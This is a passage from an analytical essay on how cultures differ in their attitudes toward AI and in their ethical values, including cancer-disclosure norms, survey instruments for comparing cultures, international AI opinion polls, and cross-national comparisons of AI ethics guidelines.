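# Ethical attitudes toward AI across cultures, and whether a machine can act on cultural values

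## What would it take for a machine to act on a culture's values?

People in different societies judge artificial intelligence differently, and they also disagree about how anyone, human or machine, should behave. Social scientists have long used questionnaires to compare the values of nations. Computer scientists who work on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to human values, look for ways to put values into a form that a machine can use. They would like to use the social scientists' results, but a medical case shows why that is harder than it sounds.

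Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer messages about test results. A patient's biopsy shows incurable cancer. The patient's son writes before the patient does and asks what the doctors found. The assistant can tell him or wait until the patient knows.

*Ethical decision making and patient autonomy* (2000) reports how 484 doctors and patients around Tokyo and Stanford, California, responded to seven short clinical stories. Most of the Americans agreed that a patient should hear of an incurable cancer before the family does, while most of the Japanese agreed that the family should hear first. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar split among 109 physicians. Those in the US tended to give a leukaemia diagnosis directly, while those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often gave it in stages or told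 a relative first.

An engineer could put such a result into the assistant in several ways. The assistant probably runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and hold a conversation. The engineer could write the survey result into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. She could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, perhaps transcripts of Japanese consultations. Or she could write a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or act, and give extra points for telling the family first in Tokyo. A learning system then tries to maximise the score. Any of these methods could change what the assistant does, but she couldn't conclude from the survey that the change would be right, even for Japan.

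For one thing, the result is old. In *Ethical Healthcare Attitudes of Japanese Citizens and Physicians* (2023), about 95% of 284 Japanese physicians put the patient first when explaining a severe condition, and nearly half of 457 members of the public put the patient's wishes first. Yet about 80% of the same physicians gave the family's wishes more weight than the patient's in decisions about life-sustaining treatment. The 2023 study used different stories and samples from the 2000 study, so comparing them doesn't give a clean measure of change. Still, an assistant that relied on the older finding would now differ from most Japanese doctors on whom to put first when explaining a severe condition.

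Findings about a culture's values also depend on whom researchers ask. In Saudi Arabia, *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* reports that 99.3% of health professionals supported telling patients the diagnosis. But only 6.7% of clinicians supported telling them that the outlook was bad, compared with 36.3% of patients and 25.3% of the public. It is unclear which of these is the Saudi view. Views also differ among ethnic groups within the United States, where *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward* (1995) found that Korean-American and Mexican-American respondents were more likely than African-American and European-American respondents to favour decisions by the family.

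A deeper difficulty is that even a perfect survey of people's beliefs would not settle how a machine should act. Most of the Japanese respondents in 2000 also agreed that doctors should tell the family that a patient is HIV-positive even if the patient objects, but that doesn't establish whether a machine should do so. The same questionnaire also provides an argument for withholding the news, because all four groups, Japanese and American, gave the patient the greatest authority overall when patient, family and doctor disagreed.

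### The terms

Culture means the values, norms and practices that a social group shares. They change over time, and members hold them to different degrees. A value is something abstract that people consider good, such as fairness or family duty. It guides choices, and its meaning depends on context. A norm is a more specific, shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, for instance that the eldest son speaks to the doctor. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola et al., 2026), a test of health advice from language models, separates norms from values. It links one norm from an Afghan health profile, that a patient may hesitate to ask questions, to two values: respect for authority and hierarchy, and politeness and harmony. A simulated patient who holds the first value but rejects the second counts as neutral on the norm.

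An attitude toward AI is a person's favourable or unfavourable response to AI, or to one use of it, and researchers usually measure it by survey. A person can hold a value and still dislike having a machine act on it. For example, a woman devoted to her family may want her son to hear the news first but dislike the idea of a machine telling him.

An ethical principle differs from all of these because it is a standard for what people ought to do, whatever they believe, such as "Respect the patient's autonomy". A result about what people believe or do is a descriptive finding. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes this distinction and places its own work on the descriptive side, but it is easy to move from describing to prescribing without noticing. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, an interview study with 41 relatives of Chinese cancer patients, describes how families manage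 the news, then recommends that doctors accommodate families while guiding a gradual move to patient-centred disclosure. The interviews support the description, but the recommendation also needs an ethical principle that has to be defended separately.

### Four instruments for comparing cultures

Most attempts to give a machine cultural values start with one of four existing instruments that psychologists or sociologists designed for other purposes.

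The World Values Survey has used a common questionnaire with national samples since the early 1980s, on topics such as religion, family, work, politics and which acts people consider justifiable. Its questions are general and not tied to particular situations, which limits its use for guiding a machine. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025) concludes from a review of earlier work and one case study that people express their cultural values differently from one use of AI to another, and that fixed databases of values may miss these differences. A single case study is weak evidence, but the conclusion is consistent with the example of the Japanese physicians, who were patient-centred about a diagnosis and family-centred about life support.

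The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such surveys to compute a map with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance of religious doctrine in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression and, according to the description that accompanies the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), reflects how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The second axis is relevant to the hospital case, but the map gives each society only one point, so it cannot show a split like that between Saudi clinicians and Saudi patients. Researchers have also placed language models on the map by giving them the survey's questions. The same description calls the drift of richer and better-educated populations toward secular and self-expressive values an "emancipatory moral progression".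 The word "progression" adds a judgment to a descriptive finding, and an engineer who uses the map should not adopt that judgment without realizing it.

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on several dimensions, originally using questionnaires filled in by IBM employees. Individualism measures how far people see themselves as responsible for themselves and their closest relatives, rather than as members of larger groups who owe each other loyalty. Power distance measures how far the less powerful accept an unequal distribution of power. Both appear in a dilemma that *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) presents to language models, in which a patient doubts a prescribed treatment and the family considers it improper to question a doctor. The scores describe countries, but users keep applying them to individuals. For *Who Decides* (2018), Alden, Friend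 and colleagues asked about 290 city residents in each of seven countries, including China, India, South Korea and the USA, how much they wanted their families involved in medical decisions. People who valued interdependence tended to want more family involvement in five of the countries, while people who valued hierarchy did so in only four. In all seven, a meaningful number wanted to be involved individually, and these people tended to want less family involvement. An assistant that inferred patients' wishes from their nationality would therefore misjudge many of them in every country.

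*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) summarises the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts most concrete values under ten broad ones and holds that acting on any value has consequences that agree with some of the others and conflict with the rest. Respondents rate a value such as equality from −1 (opposed to it) to 7 (of supreme importance). This gives an engineer numerical ratings to work with and a theory of how values conflict. However, the list of broad values is fixed and may leave out what matters in a given place. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) build on Schwartz but do not limit their model to his values, because in their own work with communities the relevant values emerged from discussion with the people involved.

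### Five parts of a working method

What would the engineer need beyond a survey? The list below is a yardstick put together for judging the methods in later sections; it is not a standard that the field has adopted. An operational framework, in this sense, has five parts:

1. A representation of values, that is, a form in which a machine can store and compare them.
2. Evidence about the people concerned, to fill that representation.
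3. Grounding, the step that says how far a concrete act or outcome realises an abstract value.
4. A decision rule that selects an act, including when values conflict and when people disagree.
5. A test of the resulting behaviour against the people concerned.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier scheme that covers the first two of these parts and some of the fourth. The scheme has three steps: identify the relevant values, estimate how much each person cares about each of them, and combine the differing results, which is called aggregation. The relative importance that a person or group gives to several values is called a value system. Grounding and the test are separate parts because a method can do everything else well and still fail at either.

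In the hospital case, representing the values is the easy part. A machine can compute with weights for patient autonomy, family duty and protection from distress, which would be enough for a start. The evidence is patchier. Surveys age, disagree with each other, and describe groups. Developers who lack records of real consultations often generate them with a language model, but Shailya and colleagues found that machine-written Indian consultations often drifted toward American patterns. In the real Indian recordings, patients took a larger part in the conversation while doctors kept firmer control of it, and the generated consultations often failed to reproduce this.

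Grounding is the easiest part to overlook because everyone thinks they know what family duty means. Osman and d'Inverno describe uHelp, an app through which neighbours ask each other for help. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should ask for more help than she offered. A community that supported older people rejected this rule because the older people mostly asked for help and seldom volunteered. It defined fairness as dividing the work evenly among the helpers. Both groups would have agreed on a questionnaire that fairness is important, but software that applied the single mothers' definition would have flagged the older people as unfair. Family duty in the hospital is ambiguous in the same way. It might require that the son hears first, or only that he is in the room when his mother hears.

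Medicine already has a candidate for the decision rule. I.M. Matters (2008), discussing a patient whose sons wanted a terminal cancer kept from her, recommends asking the patient at the outset how she wants information handled. If she wants to know, the doctor must tell her; if she prefers that her sons deal with it, that preference counts. This is a good rule, and it makes the national average much less important. But it is not culturally neutral, because it lets the patient decide, and a family that considers it cruel even to raise the subject will object. It also doesn't cover a patient who can no longer answer, in which case the assistant would still need something like a group's values.

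The remaining step is to test the assistant by asking patients, relatives and clinicians whether they accept what it did, but researchers often use a substitute. In Varadarajan and colleagues' benchmark, the patients are simulated, and a language model both writes the checklist for a good answer and marks the answers against it. On a sample of 50 answers, that model agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 62% of the time. This method is a reasonable way to compare many systems cheaply, but its results are weak evidence that an Afghan or Nepali patient would be content with the answers.

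### The claim that no such method exists

Writers on AI ethics often say that frameworks of this kind are lacking, but they differ on what is missing. Zhou and Chen (2022), in *AI Ethics*, complained that the field concentrated on naming abstract principles and had lost touch with practice. *Lost in Translation* (2026) finds that the official documents, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, share an assumption that values stated abstractly enough will apply everywhere. By the standard above, such documents offer little more than a list of values.

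Computer scientists make more exact complaints. Osman and d'Inverno wrote that engineers had no formal model of values on which to build data structures and algorithms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that work on which values a system should follow was comparatively rare and mostly conceptual, with no process that anyone could carry out. Writing about African markets in *Beyond Models*, Ndlovu (2025) called practical frameworks for building cultural intelligence into AI systems "underdeveloped". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues know of no proposal that solves value learning as a whole, although researchers have studied parts of it separately.

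These statements do not carry equal weight. Osman and d'Inverno describe a gap and then propose their own model, which supplies a representation and a way to do grounding, so the gap is at least smaller than it was. Ndlovu also offers a remedy, tried out in a shopping assistant from his own laboratory. Its main result is that 89% of 602 users preferred WhatsApp to a website, which says little about whether the assistant acted on anyone's values. The review by McKinlay and colleagues has no such product to promote, but its search for papers ended in November 2023, so it misses the recent work on steering language models. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues claim only that the pieces exist and nobody has joined them, which is the most modest version and probably the easiest to defend.

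Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, thinks that all this misplaces the problem. In her view, the field has plenty of technique but understands too little about what values are. She borrows an example from philosophy in which a wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid, and only someone who knows the social setting can tell them apart. Values, she argues, arise in social practice, and an engineer cannot extract them from behaviour and write them down. If she is right, the representation and the grounding will both fail, and better data will not fix them. Her objection is hard to settle in the abstract, but one could observe whether systems that rest on written-down values keep giving offence in situations their designers did not foresee, as they should if she is right.

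## How much do attitudes toward AI differ between countries, and is culture the cause?

Most of the evidence that cultures disagree about AI comes from opinion polls. But people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with their culture, for example because a machine could do their job or because they distrust the government that would regulate AI. The polls therefore show fairly well how much attitudes differ between countries, but much less well why they differ.

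### Four large surveys

The most fully documented of these surveys comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes ask people in their own countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. One question asked how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. On average, about 60% were very or somewhat worried. The share ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, and was 68% in the United States. Two more questions asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car and having a robot operate on them. If answers from 0 to 3 count as uncomfortable, 57% were uncomfortable with the car and about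 half with the robot surgeon.

The ISSP has two weaknesses for comparing cultures. Nineteen of its 29 countries are European, and China, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are absent. The interviews also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the difference between countries may come from when people were asked. People in some countries answered around the time ChatGPT appeared, and people in others answered three years later.

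The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a 37-country survey on 17 September 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports growing awareness of AI and growing concern in some places. The interviews probably took place between 8 February and 13 May 2026, the dates that Pew's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) gives for a survey of about three dozen countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the main figures. A median of 46% of adults (the middle value across the 37 countries) expected AI to mean fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, followed by the United States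 at 71%. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more. A median of 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in general, and 41% felt both equally.

Five days later Gallup, another American pollster, published results that seemed to point the other way. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Negative feelings prevailed only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Gallup ran the study with Microsoft and plans to extend it to 140 countries.

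Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth edition of a yearly poll, covers 32 countries. Almost as many people said AI makes them nervous as said it makes them excited, and often the same people said both. People in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous.

### Why Pew and Gallup seem to disagree

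Much of the disagreement comes from what the pollsters asked and whom they counted. In the American version of its question, Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel (Pew Research Center, 2026). They could answer that they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The large group who chose the third answer counted toward neither side. Gallup compared the number of people with positive feelings to the number with negative ones.

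The "equally" option could account for the whole difference, but other differences probably matter too. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers an earlier survey of 25 countries, reports medians of 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. As a rough check, if these figures came from a single country and everyone in the mixed group had to pick a side, the excited side would win only if it gained more than 30 of those 42 points, or about seven in ten. That is possible but seems unlikely.

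Gallup reported the expected impact of AI only for people who knew of it, a median of 81% of adults. Pew found in 2025 that people with less education had generally heard less about AI and leaned more toward concern, so leaving out the unaware probably tilts Gallup's result toward optimism. The surveys also covered different topics. Someone can expect AI to help them every day and still think that it will destroy jobs, and would then count toward both an optimistic result and a pessimistic one.

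On their most similar questions, Pew and Gallup both found more negative than positive feeling about AI in the United States. In June 2026, Pew found 52% of Americans mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", citing high levels in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. But the Philippines had the highest level of concern on all three ISSP questions, and in Pew's 2025 survey about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, about as many as in Italy or the United States.

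### A country's rank depends on the use of AI

South Korea's results show why a single ranking is a poor measure of a country's attitude toward AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share of the 25 countries. A year later, South Korea tied for the highest share expecting AI to reduce jobs. Bautista and colleagues also found South Koreans and Japanese more comfortable than most with both driverless cars and robotic surgery. These views are compatible, since people who believe that machines work well might trust one to perform surgery and also expect it to replace a surgeon.

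Americans are more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on robotic surgery. In the ISSP, 82% of respondents in the Philippines were worried about jobs, yet in Pew's survey more Filipinos were unsure how AI would affect employment than predicted job losses. Worrying about an outcome is different from predicting it, though newspapers often report the two as if they were the same.

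GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, also finds that support can vary widely with the task. For this reason, Dong, Conway and colleagues separate fears by domain in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. A national score for "attitude toward AI" would therefore be a poor guide even to whether patients want the hospital assistant, let alone to which ethical principles they want it to follow.

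### Wide gaps between countries, most variation within them

Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes toward AI, while more than 93% is among people in the same country. This is consistent with large gaps between particular countries, such as the 39-point gap between Finland and the Philippines on job worries.

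The 5 to 7% is an intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between groups. For a yes-or-no answer such as "worried" or "not worried", researchers usually estimate it with a multilevel logistic model. The model assumes that each person has some hidden level of worry, made up of a country's typical level plus a personal departure from it, and that anyone above a threshold answers "worried". The personal departures follow a bell-like curve called the logistic distribution, whose variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. So:

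intraclass correlation = between-country variance / (between-country variance + 3.29)

A value of 6%, in the middle of the reported range, gives a between-country variance of 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94, or 0.21. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.46. These quantities are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of worried people divided by the number who aren't. If 60% are worried, the log-odds are ln(60/40), or 0.41. A country one standard deviation above that has log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% worried. A country one standard deviation below has log-odds of −0.05, or about 49% worried.

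A between-country share of 6% implies a gap of about 21 points between two fairly typical countries. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 37% to 79%. The observed range of 43% to 82% is roughly what one would expect from 29 countries, so the headline gap is consistent with the small between-country share.

The small percentage matters for predicting what a particular person thinks. Finland and the Philippines are near the two ends of the range. For a randomly chosen person from each, the chance that both are worried is 0.43 × 0.82, or 35%, and the chance that neither is worried is 0.57 × 0.18, or 10%, so they give the same answer about 45% of the time. Nationality is an even weaker predictor for two countries nearer the middle.

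The 93% of variation found within countries reflects misread questions, passing moods and careless answers as well as lasting disagreement, so it overstates how deeply people in the same country are divided. A sample with fewer European countries might also show a larger share of variation between countries. But even if that share doubled to 12%, most of the variation would still be within countries.

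### Income, regime, exposure and age

National income seems a promising explanation for the remaining differences. According to a chapter title in Pew's 2026 report, concerns are especially widespread in high-income countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a separate June 2026 poll by the firm Public First, in which people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic. Income could plausibly affect attitudes because rich countries have more of the office jobs that language models can do.

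However, part of the gap between richer and poorer countries comes from people who don't know. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to predict job losses, largely because poorer people were more often unsure. A country where many people are unsure will have a low figure for "fewer jobs" even if few of them are optimistic. Income also explains only some of the differences between countries. Japan and South Korea are rich and comfortable with driverless cars, while the Philippines is much poorer and the most worried country in the ISSP.

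A country's political system is a less obvious possible cause. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) uses an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, run between November 2024 and January 2025. It compares each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which goes from 0 to 10. Average acceptance of AI and trust in it were lower in more democratic countries. The table shows how much each outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7, changes with one extra point on the index.

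| Other factors held constant | Acceptance of AI | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Sex, age, education, GDP per person | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

Before controlling for other variables, a country that is five points more democratic scores about 0.67 lower on acceptance. After controlling for all the study's other variables, the difference falls to 0.23, and the remaining effect on trust is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The pattern holds when Kiss and Rosa-García drop China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, when they use democracy scores from 2017, and when they use two other democracy indices. They suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions from above may object less to opaque decisions from a machine.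 People in authoritarian states may also be more careful about criticising a technology that their government promotes. The data don't show which explanation is right. Egypt is an exception to the pattern, because it is authoritarian but Gallup found that negative feelings prevail there.

Controlling for AI literacy (knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and training) weakens the link between democracy and attitudes toward AI more than controlling for income and demographics does. This may mean that attitudes depend on familiarity with AI rather than on democracy. But people who like AI also have more reason to learn about it, so controlling for literacy may remove part of the attitude the analysis is trying to explain.

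Gallup also found that people who use AI more tend to trust it more and feel better about it, but Diego-Rosell says the biggest unanswered question is which causes which. The relationship also varies by country. Several Western countries have many daily users and a lot of worry, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Knowing more about AI doesn't always reassure people either. In Pew's 2026 survey, those who had heard the most about AI were more concerned about its effect on jobs.

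Age differences explain little of the gap between countries. In 18 of the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. But if 30% of people under 35 and 45% of everyone else were concerned, a country where half the adults are under 35 would have 37.5% concerned, and a country where only a quarter are would have about 41%. Even that large difference in age structure produces a gap of less than four points, whereas South Korea and the United States were more than 30 points apart. The age pattern also isn't stable. In June 2026, 55% of Americans under 30 were mainly concerned, level with those over 65, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

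### Response style and cultural values

Some differences may come from response style, a habit of agreeing, choosing extremes or staying near the middle whatever the question is about. A habit of picking high numbers can't explain the Philippine results, because high numbers on the ISSP's comfort questions mean comfort, and Filipinos were unusually uncomfortable. The results for Japan and South Korea are more open to doubt. Cross-cultural researchers have long suspected that East Asian respondents favour middle answers, and the ISSP comparison of countries uses the share who answered from 0 to 3. Someone who answers 5 out of habit lowers that share without being comfortable. Also comparing the share who answered from 7 to 10 would show how much of the apparent comfort is real.

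When Kiss and Rosa-García added an index of individualism to their analysis, the link between democracy and the first two outcomes remained. This suggests that individualism doesn't explain the link, though cultural scores were missing for some countries and, as they acknowledge, not at random. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger study by S. Wang, published in 2025, that included Hofstede's cultural dimensions for 20 countries. It found that social and demographic factors explained most of the differences in how people saw AI, and that men, younger people and the better educated were more positive.

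The effect of power distance, or acceptance of unequal power, is very hard to separate from the effects of wealth and democracy, because countries with high power distance also tend to be poorer and less democratic. Power distance would seem the best cultural explanation, since people who defer to authority might also defer to a machine that an authority has installed. But the main measure of regime, the Democracy Index, already includes some culture, because "political culture" is one of its five components. The other two democracy indices produced similar results, so this component probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

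A correlation across a few dozen countries can show that two things go together, and it can also weaken an explanation. Across 47 countries, more democratic countries tend to be less accepting of AI, with a correlation of about −0.7. Chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.29 in either direction only one time in 20. People in emerging economies are more accepting of AI, but accounting for democracy removes 35 to 40% of that difference, and adding demographics and AI literacy removes most of the rest.

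The analysis cannot reliably separate causes that occur together. Its fullest version has 11 explanatory variables and 47 countries, or about four countries per variable, and neighbouring countries with a shared history aren't really independent cases. As with Hofstede's scores, a result about countries need not hold for the people in them. Such explanations can also account only for variation between countries. Democracy alone accounts for 49% of the variation in countries' average acceptance, but if only about 6% of the variation among individuals lies between countries, as in the ISSP, that amounts to about 3% of the variation among individuals.

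### How Germans and Chinese weigh risks and benefits

Brauner and colleagues looked more closely at how attitudes form, but in a small sample of 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. Each participant judged 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as drive cars, explain its decisions or know people's secrets. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky and how beneficial it would be for them, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%.

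The two groups did not differ significantly on how likely the developments were. The Chinese participants saw less risk (3.5% against 18.4%) and more benefit (21.5% against 7.1%), and their overall evaluation was positive at 19.7%, while the German one was negative at −11.9%. The researchers then worked out how each group's average ratings of risk and benefit predicted its overall evaluation of a statement. With +1 standing for +100%, the results were:

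- Germany: value = −0.10 − 0.34 × risk + 0.72 × benefit
- China: value = +0.10 − 0.46 × risk + 0.48 × benefit

In these equations, risk lowers the German evaluation slightly less than the Chinese one, and benefit affects it more. This contradicts the common view that Germans reject technology because they dwell on its risks. German participants rated AI about as highly as Chinese participants did when they saw a clear use for it, but much lower when it seemed useless. For a statement with neutral risk, the equations predict 0.47 for Germany and 0.49 for China if the benefit is 0.8, and −0.46 and −0.14 if the benefit is −0.5.

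That reading may be too simple. The difference between the two risk coefficients is about as large as its margin of uncertainty, and the difference between the benefit coefficients is borderline. The difference in the starting points, −0.10 against +0.10, is much more certain and accounts for about two thirds of the 32-point gap in overall evaluation. This means the Chinese participants were more favourable even toward statements with the same risk and benefit ratings, and most of the gap lies outside the trade-off that the study set out to measure.

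The samples can't represent either country. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Most participants were young and well educated, and about 70% of the Chinese group were women, compared with about 40% of the German group. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so the average rating for one statement comes from about a dozen people in each country. All the German participants who rated the idea that AI would know people's secrets gave it the lowest possible score, but few people rated it. The two groups also did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI.

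Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government, which they did not measure, may explain the higher Chinese starting point, since several earlier studies had linked such trust to more favourable views of AI. Pew's 2025 survey offers some support for this. People who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. That trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the United States, under a Republican president, it was 54% among people who were or leaned Republican and 36% among those who were or leaned Democratic. If such trust explains the difference between Germans and Chinese, an election or a scandal could change that difference much faster than a culture changes.

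## Do cultures want different ethical principles from AI, or understand the same ones differently?

Polls about comfort and concern don't measure what people want an AI system to respect. Most discussions of that question start from the ethics guidelines that governments, companies and professional bodies have published, mostly since 2016. These guidelines seem at first to agree closely. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them and sorted their contents by hand into 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

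No principle appeared in all 84 documents, though, and each heading includes many different demands. A document could count toward "justice and fairness" by calling for unbiased data, a right to appeal, wider access to AI or a fair share of its benefits. A guideline that asks only for appeals is therefore counted as agreeing with one that asks only for wider access. Under transparency, some drafters wanted companies to disclose source code, and others wanted them to disclose the limits of the system or the money invested in it. Jobin and colleagues themselves reported that the documents diverge on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out.

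Cultures that share a word for a principle can still differ in how much priority they give it or in what they mean by it. For example, the hospital assistant could tell a son about his mother's cancer before she knows. Two people may agree that this breaches her privacy but disagree about whether sparing her a shock justifies it. They differ in priority. A third person may see no breach because she thinks news about a mother belongs to the family. She differs from the other two over what privacy means. An engineer can handle a difference in priority by changing a weight, but a difference in meaning is a problem with the grounding, which changing a weight won't fix.

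### Agreement among those who write guidelines

The collection of 84 documents could not show much about cultures. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of them, and China and the countries of Africa and South America issued none. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Jobin and colleagues accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which excluded any guideline available only in Chinese.

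Later reviews are broader. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200 documents from 37 countries and identifies 17 principles. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes the Linking AI Principles project, which found eight principles common to the major frameworks. The number evidently depends on how a reviewer groups the principles. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* notes that the reviews it compares share only one core principle, justice and fairness.

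Younas (2025) offers the most optimistic reading in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*. He reviewed the same Linking AI Principles collection, which by then held more than 100 frameworks, including some from China, Japan and the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent, and found ten recurring themes. He grants that fairness may come from equal rights in one tradition, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law, but thinks it matters more that all of them recognise fairness as a question worth tackling together. He also observes that many frameworks cite one another, which he takes as a sign that an ethics is forming between cultures. The citations could equally mean that a fairly small circle of drafters read each other's work and borrow its vocabulary, which would make their frameworks seem to agree whatever their publics think.

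Differences between documents are also hard to attribute to culture. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* contrasts European guidelines, which put human agency, privacy and non-discrimination first, with an American initiative that stressed innovation, market leadership and national security alongside ethics. These priorities may reflect what each government was trying to achieve at the time. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds that explainability and reliability became more prominent in national strategies after 2020, while countries continued to diverge on human values and inclusion. It also finds that the European Commission gives diversity and inclusion more prominence than many EU member states do, a gap few people would attribute to culture. Documents also differ by the type of organisation that produced them. In Jobin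 and colleagues' collection, data protection offices tended to favour audits, while companies tended to favour technical fixes.

### Fairness and privacy in two official texts

Reading two documents closely gives better evidence of what their principles mean than counting principles across many documents. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares eight principles from a Chinese national committee on AI governance with seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group. Both texts include fairness. In the European text, fairness applies to people who might suffer discrimination because of their gender, ethnicity or disability. In the Chinese text, it means that developers should help upgrade all industries, reduce disparities between regions and prevent data monopolies. A lending system that treated men and women alike but served only the richest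 provinces could meet the European standard but not the Chinese one.

Both texts also include privacy. In Europe it protects personal data from companies and the state. In the Chinese guidelines, Fung and Etienne argue, it protects people from companies and malicious actors, while the state keeps full access. The texts also differ in how strictly they require fairness. Under the European text AI must be fair, while the Chinese committee wants developers to eliminate prejudice as far as possible.

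Fung and Etienne trace these differences to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of state and family on one side, and to the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarian rule on the other. This explanation is weaker than the comparison itself. A government that writes its own rules has an obvious reason to exempt itself, whatever its cultural tradition. Japan also shares much of the Confucian heritage, yet by their own account its people have relatively low trust in government, lower than Germans do. Fung and Etienne show that two committees meant different things by the same words, but they don't show whether two populations do.

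### What 829 users chose

For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 246 people in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. They ran a discrete choice experiment, which infers what people value from a series of forced choices instead of ratings. Each participant imagined an AI system helping with a medical diagnosis and treatment, assessing a bank loan, or teaching a course, and then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system came with four of Jobin and colleagues' 11 principles, drawn at random and explained in short bullet points.

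The analysis assumes that each principle adds a fixed amount, its coefficient, to the attractiveness V of a system. The probability of choosing system A over system B is then:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

If the two systems are equally attractive, the probability of choosing A is 50%. Suppose privacy then replaces solidarity in A. Every system in the experiment had exactly four principles, so adding one means removing another, and because solidarity is the zero point of the scale, this swap changes A's score by the privacy coefficient alone. The Australian coefficient for privacy is 0.372, so the probability of choosing A rises to e^0.372 / (e^0.372 + 1), or about 59%. With the Chinese coefficient of 0.076, it rises only to about 52%.

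| Principle | Guidelines naming it (of 84) | All participants | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 47 | 0.226 | 0.372 | 0.076 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 0.176 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| Transparency | 73 | 0.155 | 0.216 | 0.126 |
| Trust | 28 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.079 |
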